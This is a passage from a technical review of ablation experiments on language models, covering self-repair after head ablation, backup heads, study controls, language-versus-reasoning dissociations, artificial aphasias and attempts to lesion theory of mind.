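where Δlogit is the observed change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In the invented example, this is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. They ablated the heads of a model with 1 billion weights on a million tokens and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so the prediction improved when the head was missing.

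Part of the repair came from a scaling step that isn't specific to any skill. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Ablating a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head adds 0.5 to it, and the scaling increases the rest by 2%. After ablation, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warned against treating the figure as precise.

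They traced another part to small numbers of neurons that counteract the output of earlier heads, and do so less once those heads are ablated. In one model with 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of a head's effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so researchers cannot identify the repairing neurons once and disable them in every later test.

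Ahmad and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in four newer models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied how strongly they damaged these neurons and measured the response of 81 later units. The contribution of 68 units to the verdict changed roughly in proportion to the damage, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the damaged neurons. The opposition was already present in the undamaged model, and ablation released it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The evidence covers only one task and units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood, so other skills may work differently.

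The amount of repair may also depend on the size of the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from one family on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …", where the correct continuation is "Mary". It compared the models after ablations that each removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, restored about 0.55 logits, while the largest, with 12 billion, still had a loss of about 0.38. The smaller model could recover more by reducing suppression, since its suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one. The larger model still compensated somewhat. When the researchers stopped selected heads from responding to a somewhat larger ablation, its loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

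Gupta and colleagues also found a real case like the invented example. When they rounded the weights of ten heads very coarsely in the smallest model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Self-repair does not always occur after ablation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched the remaining connections for a replacement. It found almost none, although it could not rule out a replacement spread over many more connections. Compensation also occurs without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers in undamaged models correct one another several times on nearly every token.

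If a second head takes over a task after an ablation, the network has another route to the same skill, but there may be no second route if an opposing neuron merely becomes less active. Repair that differs between tasks can also make an impairment look selective when it isn't. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits to both arithmetic and grammar, and later layers restore 0.2 on arithmetic but 1.4 on grammar. The losses would be 1.8 and 0.6, so the head would appear specialized for arithmetic.

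### Why single ablations miss backups

Suppose that either of two parts of a model is enough for a skill. Removing only one leaves the skill intact because the other still works. A researcher who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the skill.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. On the "Mary and John" task, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the correct name to the output. The intact model prefers the correct name by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads reduces that preference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together reduces it by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone.

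Testing every pair would take 10,296 ablations for 144 heads, and around 60 billion for a model with 350,000 neurons. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from parts already known to matter. They measure how much ablating each remaining head harms the intact model's performance, then repeat the measurement with the known parts removed. A head whose ablation does more harm the second time is probably a backup. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in the intact model, so gradient-based scores can miss it as well.

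Shapley values, which come from game theory, give credit to redundant parts in another way. Imagine adding the parts to an empty network one at a time, in every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins. Let v be 1 when the skill works and 0 when it does not. For two parts,

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either part is enough for the skill, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is φ(A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. B's value is also ½. Both values are the same if the skill needs both parts, because each part then adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. Shapley values therefore show that both parts matter, but researchers need separate and joint ablations to tell whether either part is enough or both are needed.

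Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied this idea to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with 144 attention heads each. They trained a small addition to each model to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, using 67 constructions such as subject-verb agreement. For each construction, they estimated how much every head contributed to accuracy. An exact calculation would require testing 2¹⁴⁴ combinations of heads, so they sampled random orders of removal and stopped testing a head once they were reasonably sure whether it helped or harmed accuracy. They also stopped each removal sequence when fewer than half the heads remained, which saves time but may undervalue backup heads that matter only after more have been removed.

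Each construction then had a list of 144 values, and Fekete and Bjerva sorted the constructions into ten groups with similar lists. Related constructions often fell into the same group. To check the groups, they removed the ten heads with the highest values for one construction and tested the model on all the others. If constructions in a group rely on the same heads, the removal should hurt performance more on the rest of that group than on constructions outside it.

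### The controls a study needs

Disabling any large set of units is likely to do some harm, so researchers need random sets for comparison. Li and Subramani used random sets with the same numbers of attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the selected set. This comparison shows whether the selected units matter more than others, but not whether they are specific to the task. With one scoring method, ablating the heads and blocks selected for a task lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those selected for other tasks.

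Removing the random sets should also do as much damage as removing the selected set. Suppose that removing the selected neurons lowers arithmetic scores by 30 points and grammar scores by 3, while removing an equal number of random neurons does almost nothing. Researchers could then enlarge the random sets until removing them also lowers arithmetic by 30 points. If grammar still falls by only 3, arithmetic is more fragile than grammar, and removing the selected neurons spares grammar no more than removing random ones does. Gong and colleagues used a similar control in their search for backups. From 5,000 random trios of heads, they kept the 16 closest to the real trio in depth and damage. Removing these did not reveal the known backups.

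Researchers should test the units they select on examples they didn't use to select them, or the result may reflect quirks of one dataset. Li and Subramani selected units on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200 others. A harder test is to use a different task that needs the same capability. For example, if neurons selected using sums written in digits also matter for sums written in words, they are less likely to handle only the format.

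As with brain injuries, the tasks also need to be similarly difficult, and researchers should compare several amounts of damage. In the study of 46 tasks, average accuracy before ablation ranged from 81% to 85% across the four groups. Researchers also need to allow for guessing, because a model that starts at 85% accuracy can lose only 35 points on a two-choice test before it reaches chance, but all 85 on a test with open answers.

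Finally, researchers have to test a broad set of abilities that the ablation should leave intact, because they may not predict where side effects will appear. Pochinkov and colleagues tested many kinds of text and dozens of exam subjects after each ablation. When they removed the neurons selected for philosophy papers, accuracy on those papers fell to 78% of its original level, close to the intended 80%. But accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament fell to 44% of its original level, much further than when they removed the neurons selected for the proceedings.

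## Do language and reasoning come apart when neurons are ablated?

Damage to the language regions on the left side of the brain can severely impair language while sparing formal reasoning. From such cases and from brain scans, many neuroscientists have concluded that the brain handles language and reasoning in separate networks. Researchers can use ablation to test whether language models also separate the two. The answer depends a lot on how much of the network they damage, and on whether they compare lists of neurons or the behaviour of the damaged model.

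### Four domains in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* sorted its 46 tasks into four domains, each matched to a network in the human brain. Eight language tasks covered grammar, word endings and word meanings, such as continuing "Some customers know these" with "men". Twenty formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine physical tasks covered questions such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine social tasks covered questions such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers assigned tasks to domains partly by judgement, because many of them have never been tested in a brain scanner.

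They ran the tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, they used attribution patching to list the most important 0.1% of feed-forward neurons. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

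In the smallest model, the overlaps of 11.1% between tasks in the same domain and 3.2% between tasks in different domains are low but far above chance. The model has about 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, and each list contains 1,311 of them. Two tasks in the same domain shared roughly 260 neurons, and tasks in different domains roughly 80, while two random lists would share one or two. The lists for different domains are therefore largely different, but they share too many neurons for chance to explain.

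Ablation gave a sharper contrast. Replacing the neurons listed for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 percentage points on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 points. The results for each domain were:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the same domain's tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss when other domains' neurons are ablated |
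|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

The language row passes the strictest test for a double dissociation, which compares the effects of the two ablations on the same tasks. Ablating language neurons hurt language tasks far more than ablating reasoning neurons did, and the reverse was true for reasoning tasks. Greater fragility in one domain cannot explain this, because ablating each set of neurons seriously harmed its own domain and barely affected the other.

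The evidence that social reasoning is separate is weaker. Its neurons overlapped significantly more with one another than with those of other domains, but the difference in ablation damage was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). Ablating other domains' neurons reduced performance on social tasks nearly half as much as ablating social neurons did. The evidence that language is separate from reasoning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one kind of reasoning is separate from another.

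The four sets of neurons were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early layers. The researchers suggest that the model first processes the structure of the text and then passes the result to neurons used for reasoning.

The researchers propose that the separation arises because mixing computations in the same neurons causes interference, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. According to one theory about the brain, specialised regions save energy because only a few neurons need to be active at a time. But a language model's training does not penalise active neurons, so energy cannot be the only reason for specialisation. The experiment's results are compatible with the interference explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

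### How much did the ablation remove?

The average loss of 25.9 points comes from counterfactual ablation, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer as well as taking information away. The researchers repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation on one Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The losses within each domain were much smaller:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
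| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The losses across domains shrank too, so the damage was still selective. The selected neurons have a strong and specific influence on the answer, but removing them lowered formal reasoning scores by only 6 to 8 points, so the rest of the network can evidently produce most answers without them. Deleting arithmetic from a model would require ablating many more neurons than the top 0.1%.

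Going further makes the damage less selective. In the same Qwen model, the researchers varied the share of neurons they replaced, using counterfactual ablation:

| Share of neurons replaced | Loss on the same domain's tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

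Ablating the top 0.05% of neurons on the list caused about 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. At 5%, the ratio was less than three. The most specialised neurons are at the top of the list and many tasks use the neurons below them, so the domains look less separate when an experiment ablates more of the list.

### Near-duplicates, short answers and GPT-2

Some of the similarity within domains may come from the choice of tasks. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each written once in digits and once in words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template that gives two worked examples before the question. Neurons selected for one version of a task should also matter for another version, and such pairs raise the average for the domain. Mathematics and computer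 code are less alike than two versions of one task, but the researchers report that they still share many more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do. The averages include both near-duplicate and less similar pairs, so they probably overstate how unified each domain is.

Every task asks for a short continuation, such as a number, a word or one of two statements, and the researchers scored neurons only at the last position before the answer. A neuron could therefore rank highly because it makes numbers or emotion words more likely as outputs, even if it plays no part in the reasoning that chooses between them. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words drew on the same neurons, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Still, none of the tasks requires a long written argument, in which a model would have to combine grammar and reasoning over many sentences.

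The free-text example, in which one ablation led to bad grammar and another to bad physics, is weaker evidence than the averages. It comes from one model's answers to one question, about a rubber band left in a hot car. The researchers also set the top 5% of neurons to zero, 50 times the share in the main experiment, to make the effects visible in a single answer.

The researchers tested whether the domains simply reflect similar wording. When they grouped the tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts gave at most 0.39. Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their wording predicted. But this extra overlap fell from 0.38 to 0.47 in standardised units with cruder measures of sentence meaning to only 0.14 with the researchers' best measure,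 and an even better one might reduce it again.

Another control was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. The researchers counted a pair of inputs as correct only if the model answered both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning, because it usually preferred the same answer for both inputs. Its neurons showed a division between language and reasoning, but no clear divisions among the three kinds of reasoning. Without the language tasks, the difference between neuron overlap within domains and across them was barely detectable (p = 0.05).

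The researchers conclude that the separation depends on whether a model can do the tasks. That is plausible, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in much more than ability. It has around 37,000 feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1% is fewer than 40, and overlaps between such short lists are unreliable. The paper also describes the effect as an order of magnitude weaker in GPT-2 than in the large models, but its figures do not support this. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them in GPT-2, and 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. An untrained copy of one of the large models would be a better control than GPT-2, because it would have the same number of neurons as the trained model but no abilities.

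### Grammar circuits in smaller models

The study considered only feed-forward neurons, although attention heads move the information that both grammar and reasoning need. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) included attention heads as well as feed-forward neurons. It compared five tasks about the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", to five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. It tested five models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

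Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each task, meaning the smallest set of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks that can do the task without the rest. Most ablation studies damage a few parts and keep the others. Here the researchers kept a few connections and gave all the others the values from an input with a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They measured how much of the skill survived with

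F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's preference for the correct answer, m_∅ is its preference when every connection carries the wrong values, and m_C is its preference when only the circuit carries the right ones. Suppose the intact model prefers "are" by 0.8, the fully corrupted model prefers "is" by 0.8, and the circuit alone prefers "are" by 0.56. Then F = (0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues enlarged each circuit until it reached this value. The average circuit needed between 0.7% and 3% of the connections, depending on the task.

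Hanna and colleagues did not find the pattern expected of a unified language network, in which the circuits for grammar and word form should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the circuits for other tasks. The median overlap was 15% for pairs of tasks about language form, 11% for pairs of other tasks, and 11% for mixed pairs. The largest overlap, 43%, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to, which gives some idea of how strongly near-duplicate tasks can inflate an average.

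A second comparison, unlike the first, separated the tasks about language form from the others. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much performance it recovered. The median was 11% between tasks about language form and 14% between the remaining tasks, but only 1% or 5% across the two groups, depending on the direction. When the researchers sorted the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the tasks about language form ended up together. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole heads and blocks, or from individual activations, instead of connections.

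These two results are compatible because overlap treats every shared connection as equally important. Two grammar circuits might share a few connections that matter a lot, while a grammar circuit and a fact circuit share just as many that hardly matter. Hanna and colleagues therefore defend the second measure, though they note that a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out connections that work against the right answer. The median of 11% is low, but some circuits did considerably better. Among circuits built from whole heads and blocks, the one for subject-verb agreement and the one for choosing between "ever" and "never" each did relatively well on the other's task.

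The conflict with the study of 46 tasks is smaller than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both used the same measure of overlap, and several of their language tasks are the same or nearly the same. Two language tasks overlapped by about 10% in the larger models and 15% in the smaller ones, so neither study found one set of parts that serves all of grammar. The studies differ on the overlap between language and other abilities, which was 1% in one and 11% in the other.

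The size of the units probably accounts for part of this difference. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included every feed-forward block, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran between these blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so grammar and arithmetic could share a block without sharing any neurons. But when they excluded everything common to all the circuits, the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%, so these common parts are not the whole explanation.

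The two methods also have different aims. A circuit has to be sufficient for nearly the whole skill, so it must include parts that many skills need, whereas a list of the top 0.1% includes only the most influential neurons. The loss of selectivity at 5% in the large models fits this explanation.

Hanna and colleagues also checked whether the overlap arose because their reasoning and memory tasks were written in ordinary language. They added two tasks that involve no grammar, sums in digits and repeating random tokens. Overlap with the grammar circuits was still 9% on average, so reading sentences is not the only source of the overlap.

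### Finding neurons that prefer sentences

Neuroscientists often locate the brain's language network by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of invented words, then looking for regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted this method to language models. They selected the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text and found that setting these units to zero harmed performance on language tasks. The results were mixed when they extended the method to reasoning, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

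Hanna and colleagues doubt that the language result reveals a language network. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences will tend to select these units, whatever their function. They are also unusually important to the model in general, and storing their values with less precision can ruin its performance. Zeroing them could therefore damage language only as part of a general loss of performance. The objection doesn't show that the selected units were in fact such outliers. One way to test this explanation would be to ablate units that have equally large activations but do not prefer sentences, compare the damage, and test reasoning as well as language after each ablation.

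### Artificial aphasias

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage. Researchers can use clinicians' long lists of aphasia symptoms to describe a damaged model's text in more detail than a test score provides. Most studies that use these lists test whether parts of language can be separated from one another, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether language can be separated from reasoning.

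Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared damage to attention with damage to feed-forward blocks in five models of about 1 billion weights each. They damaged one layer at a time, setting a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero in one of its four attention matrices or three feed-forward matrices. They then used another language model to check the 112,426 resulting outputs for symptoms such as missing function words, invented words and endless repetition.

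Both kinds of damage caused the full range of symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage. Feed-forward damage produced more answers that were vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the form of words. These differences were reliable across prompts and models, but the largest that Roll and colleagues list for any symptom was 2.2 percentage points. Attention and feed-forward blocks evidently have different functions, but neither kind of damage removed one part of language and left the others intact.

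The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, and problems with fluency and word sounds peaked after damage around 60% of the way through the network. Beyond about 70%, damage had almost no effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues that found a different order when models named pictures. Early damage stopped the models from answering, middle damage caused errors of meaning, and late damage produced invented words. In the experiment by Roll and colleagues, invented words came mainly from damage to relatively early layers. The depth at which damage causes a particular symptom may therefore depend on the task.

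Roll and colleagues applied the same scoring to 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia, and found that the models' symptoms did not combine as human ones do. Unclear meaning affected 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' outputs, while repetition loops affected 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the models' outputs. In a smaller set of texts that human specialists had rated, 50 of the 306 human samples and none of the 255 model samples fitted a classical type of aphasia. Part of the difference may arise because the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

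*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports more success in producing specific types of aphasia, but the researchers searched for attention heads that would produce them when disabled. They trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and machine gibberish, then ranked heads by how far disabling each one moved a model's story towards a chosen type. They disabled more and more heads until the classifier gave that type a probability above one half, then restored every head that wasn't needed to keep the probability above that level. This worked in 38 of 42 attempts across seven models. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers.

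A search of this kind can show that some set of heads produces the pattern, but not that the pattern is typical of damage to the model. A single reverse case among thousands of damaged networks is likewise weak evidence about how the network is organised. The study concludes that language functions are "densely entangled". Head sets for different types of aphasia overlapped significantly, as did the directions in activation space that pushed an undamaged model towards each type. The effects of disabling heads carried over poorly to tasks unlike those used to train the classifier, whereas those of adding a direction carried over well.

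### Experts and ordinary feed-forward blocks

Capabilities might be easier to separate in models built from experts, since the router already sends different tokens to different experts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared a model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers to a similar model with ordinary feed-forward blocks. They fine-tuned copies of each on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. They identified the units that the fine-tuning relied on most, then overwrote up to 2% of the units in the original models with random weights, targeting those ones. They gave the damaged models a text version of a clinical test scored out of 100.

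Both models scored about 94 before the damage. Targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage to the same number of units. In the ordinary model, the two kinds of targeted damage soon lowered the score to similar levels. In the model with experts, damage to the Wernicke units lowered the score faster than damage to the Broca units, and the gap was widest at 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model spreads the two functions over overlapping units, while the model with experts keeps them more separate.

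The measurements give this conclusion only modest support. The score adds up speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a gap between two totals may mean only that one ablation did more damage overall. It would be evidence of separation if one ablation did more harm to comprehension and the other did more harm to speech. Wang and colleagues' selection method also favours experts that the router uses often, because experts that receive more tokens accumulate more of the training signal used to rank them. Ablating frequently used experts would do more damage than ablating random ones even if no expert had a special role in language. A comparison with random sets of experts that the router uses equally often would remove this doubt.

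Wang and colleagues also found some evidence that experts have more specific roles. When they disabled units one by one and tested the models' grammar, the experts linked to each type of aphasia mattered for particular constructions. In the ordinary model, the selected units mattered across many constructions, and the pattern was much the same for both types. But these results come from one pair of models, and 2% of the experts is only about 20 units.

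### Do model families differ?

All six models in the study of 46 tasks showed the same pattern, but to different degrees. Damage within a domain was 11 to 12 times the damage across domains in the two Qwen models and the OLMo model, 6.4 times in the Llama model, and 6.1 and 8.5 times in the two Mistral models. Size does not explain the ranking, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as OLMo and the smaller Qwen model. Differences in the tasks used may explain some of it. The researchers tested each model only on tasks it could do reasonably well, which left 35 for OLMo and all 46 for the larger Qwen model, so the averages cover different sets of task pairs.

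Roll and colleagues found that symptom profiles in the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families had similarities between 0.91 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions of each symptom. Such scores can be high merely because the same few symptoms, such as repetition loops, are common in every damaged model, so they are weak evidence that the families divide grammar from reasoning in the same way.

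Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage returned only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Further training to follow instructions also reduced the number of symptoms by 81%, although their proportions changed little. The six large models had all received this training, but the five smaller ones that Hanna and colleagues examined had not. The two studies therefore differ in model size and training as well as method. Running both methods on the same models would show which difference matters.

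## Can social reasoning be damaged without damaging the understanding of context?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Psychologists often test it with stories in which a character is mistaken about something. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She reads the label and does not look inside. Someone who follows the story should answer that the bag contains popcorn and that Sam believes it contains chocolate.

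To say correctly what Sam believes is in the bag, a model has to keep track of what the bag holds, what the label says and whether Sam looked inside. If an ablation leads to wrong answers, it may have damaged the model's reasoning about minds or only its ability to follow a text. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found only weak evidence that social reasoning has neurons of its own. In an earlier experiment, the damaged models also did worse on other tasks, although the deficit had at first seemed much more selective.

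### A tiny change to the weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual weights that matter for theory of mind. They used stories like the one about Sam to score each weight by its Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They then replaced the highest-scoring weights in each matrix with the average of the matrix's other weights.

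At first, this also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on a large collection of web text and spared any that ranked highly there too. They checked ordinary text prediction with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log p(next token))

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

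The test stories came in false-belief and control versions. In one false-belief version, James leaves his car keys in a drawer and his wife moves them to a cabinet while he is out, so he should be expected to look in the drawer. In a control version, he watches her move them, so he should be expected to look in the cabinet. The main score averages two kinds of false-belief story and six kinds of control story. The table also gives a separate average for each group, calculated from the study's figures.

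| Model | Main score | False-belief items | Control items | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.8 → 51.7 | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Changing around 0.001% of the weights substantially lowered the main score in most models. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers changed at most 0.003% of the weights, or about 240,000 of 8 billion. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on theory of mind or perplexity.

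There are several reasons to doubt that these results show a selective loss of theory of mind. Wu and colleagues describe the changes in perplexity as marginal, yet perplexity rose by about a fifth in two of the models above. They also tried 25 amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score most, which probably exaggerates the effect. The selected weights might also matter for many other tasks, and the random control does not rule this out.

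Scores on the control items, which are stories in which nobody is mistaken, are a further reason for doubt. In Llama 3 8B, false-belief scores fell by 31 points and control scores by less than 7, as expected if the damage mainly affected reasoning about mistaken beliefs. But in the version trained to follow instructions, false-belief scores rose slightly while control scores fell by 13 points.

### What else the models lost

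Wu and colleagues next asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word, which requires no understanding of other minds. Most of the damaged models did significantly worse, especially on long passages, even though the scoring counted only how many of the original tokens appeared in the answer, in any order.

Most of the damaged models also lost accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The losses were larger in subjects such as business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios. They were smaller in global facts and high school mathematics, and some scores improved. Wu and colleagues suggest that the harder-hit subjects are closer to theory of mind, but also that the weights may be related to short-term memory. The copying results fit the short-term memory explanation better, because a model can recall a fact from its weights but has to take the details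 of a scenario from the prompt.

Perplexity was a poor test of whether the damage was selective. The researchers had spared the weights that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, so the low perplexity was partly a result of how they chose the weights. Perplexity is also an average over many tokens, most of which a model may be able to predict from the last few words. It can stay low even if the model makes serious errors on the few tokens that depend on a detail much earlier in the text.

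### Word order and the first token

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way attention heads represent word order. A head computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens by taking their dot products, and a larger product means more attention. Most of the tested models use rotary position encoding, which treats each list as a series of pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

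θ = p · b^(−2m/d)

Here p is the token's position, m is the number of the pair, d is the length of the list and b is a large constant. If one pair turns by 10° per token, it has turned by 30° at position 3 and 80° at position 8, a difference of 50°. The difference is the same between positions 103 and 108, so the head can use it to measure the distance between two tokens.

Later pairs turn more slowly and tend to have larger activations. The weights Wu and colleagues selected were concentrated around the pairs with the largest activations, so changing them disturbed this position signal.

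The change also affected attention to the first token. A head's attention always adds up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and many heads put it on the first token. Where this attention had shifted in Llama 3 8B, the average angle between the query and the first token's key had grown from 66.5° to 69.2°. With the average lengths reported in the study, their dot product would fall by about a fifth. Attention then moves to other tokens. One head stopped attending to words such as "the" and "of" and attended to commas instead.

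Jamba, the only model tested without rotary encoding, gave a different result. None of the tested amounts of damage lowered its theory-of-mind score. This fits the explanation, but Jamba also differs from the other models in much of its architecture. A more direct test would be to restore the original attention to the first token in a damaged model and check whether the score recovers.

Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release that the results suggest models use patterns for tracking word positions to form "beliefs" and make social inferences. That may be true, but models need to track word positions for almost any task involving text, so the experiment provides little evidence that social reasoning has its own weights.

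### Belief tracking with stricter controls

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used several control tasks from the start in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They gave 20 models stories about people's beliefs and similar stories that didn't involve beliefs, such as one about an out-of-date printed bus timetable. They then zeroed up to 1% of units, choosing those whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activations hardly differed.

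Ablating the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Theory of mind fell by 0.25 on the analysis's transformed accuracy scale, only 0.06 more than after the comparison ablation, so about three-quarters of the loss was not specific to the selected units. The comparison may also understate the general damage. Hanna and colleagues warn that zeroing units with unusually large activations can cause such damage, and the comparison units are unlikely to include them because their activations hardly differ between conditions.

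The ablation did not clearly lower performance on two general language tests. However, the difference between the losses on pragmatics and language was too uncertain to show that language was spared (0.17, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.41). In a further check on some of the models, the ablation harmed entity tracking (remembering where things are as a story changes) about as much as it harmed theory of mind. It harmed analogical reasoning less consistently.

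Sahin's undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), also points to a shared mechanism. Sahin found attention heads in one 14-billion-parameter model that detect when an earlier representation no longer matches the world. These heads matter whether the representation is a person's belief or an old photograph. One of Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests subtracted responses to outdated records from responses to beliefs, which could miss such heads because they respond to both.

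The clearest separation appears on a much narrower task. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and asked them to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They found a small subspace for each question that seemed to select which colour the model reported, and removed one subspace at a time from the activations at the end of the question.

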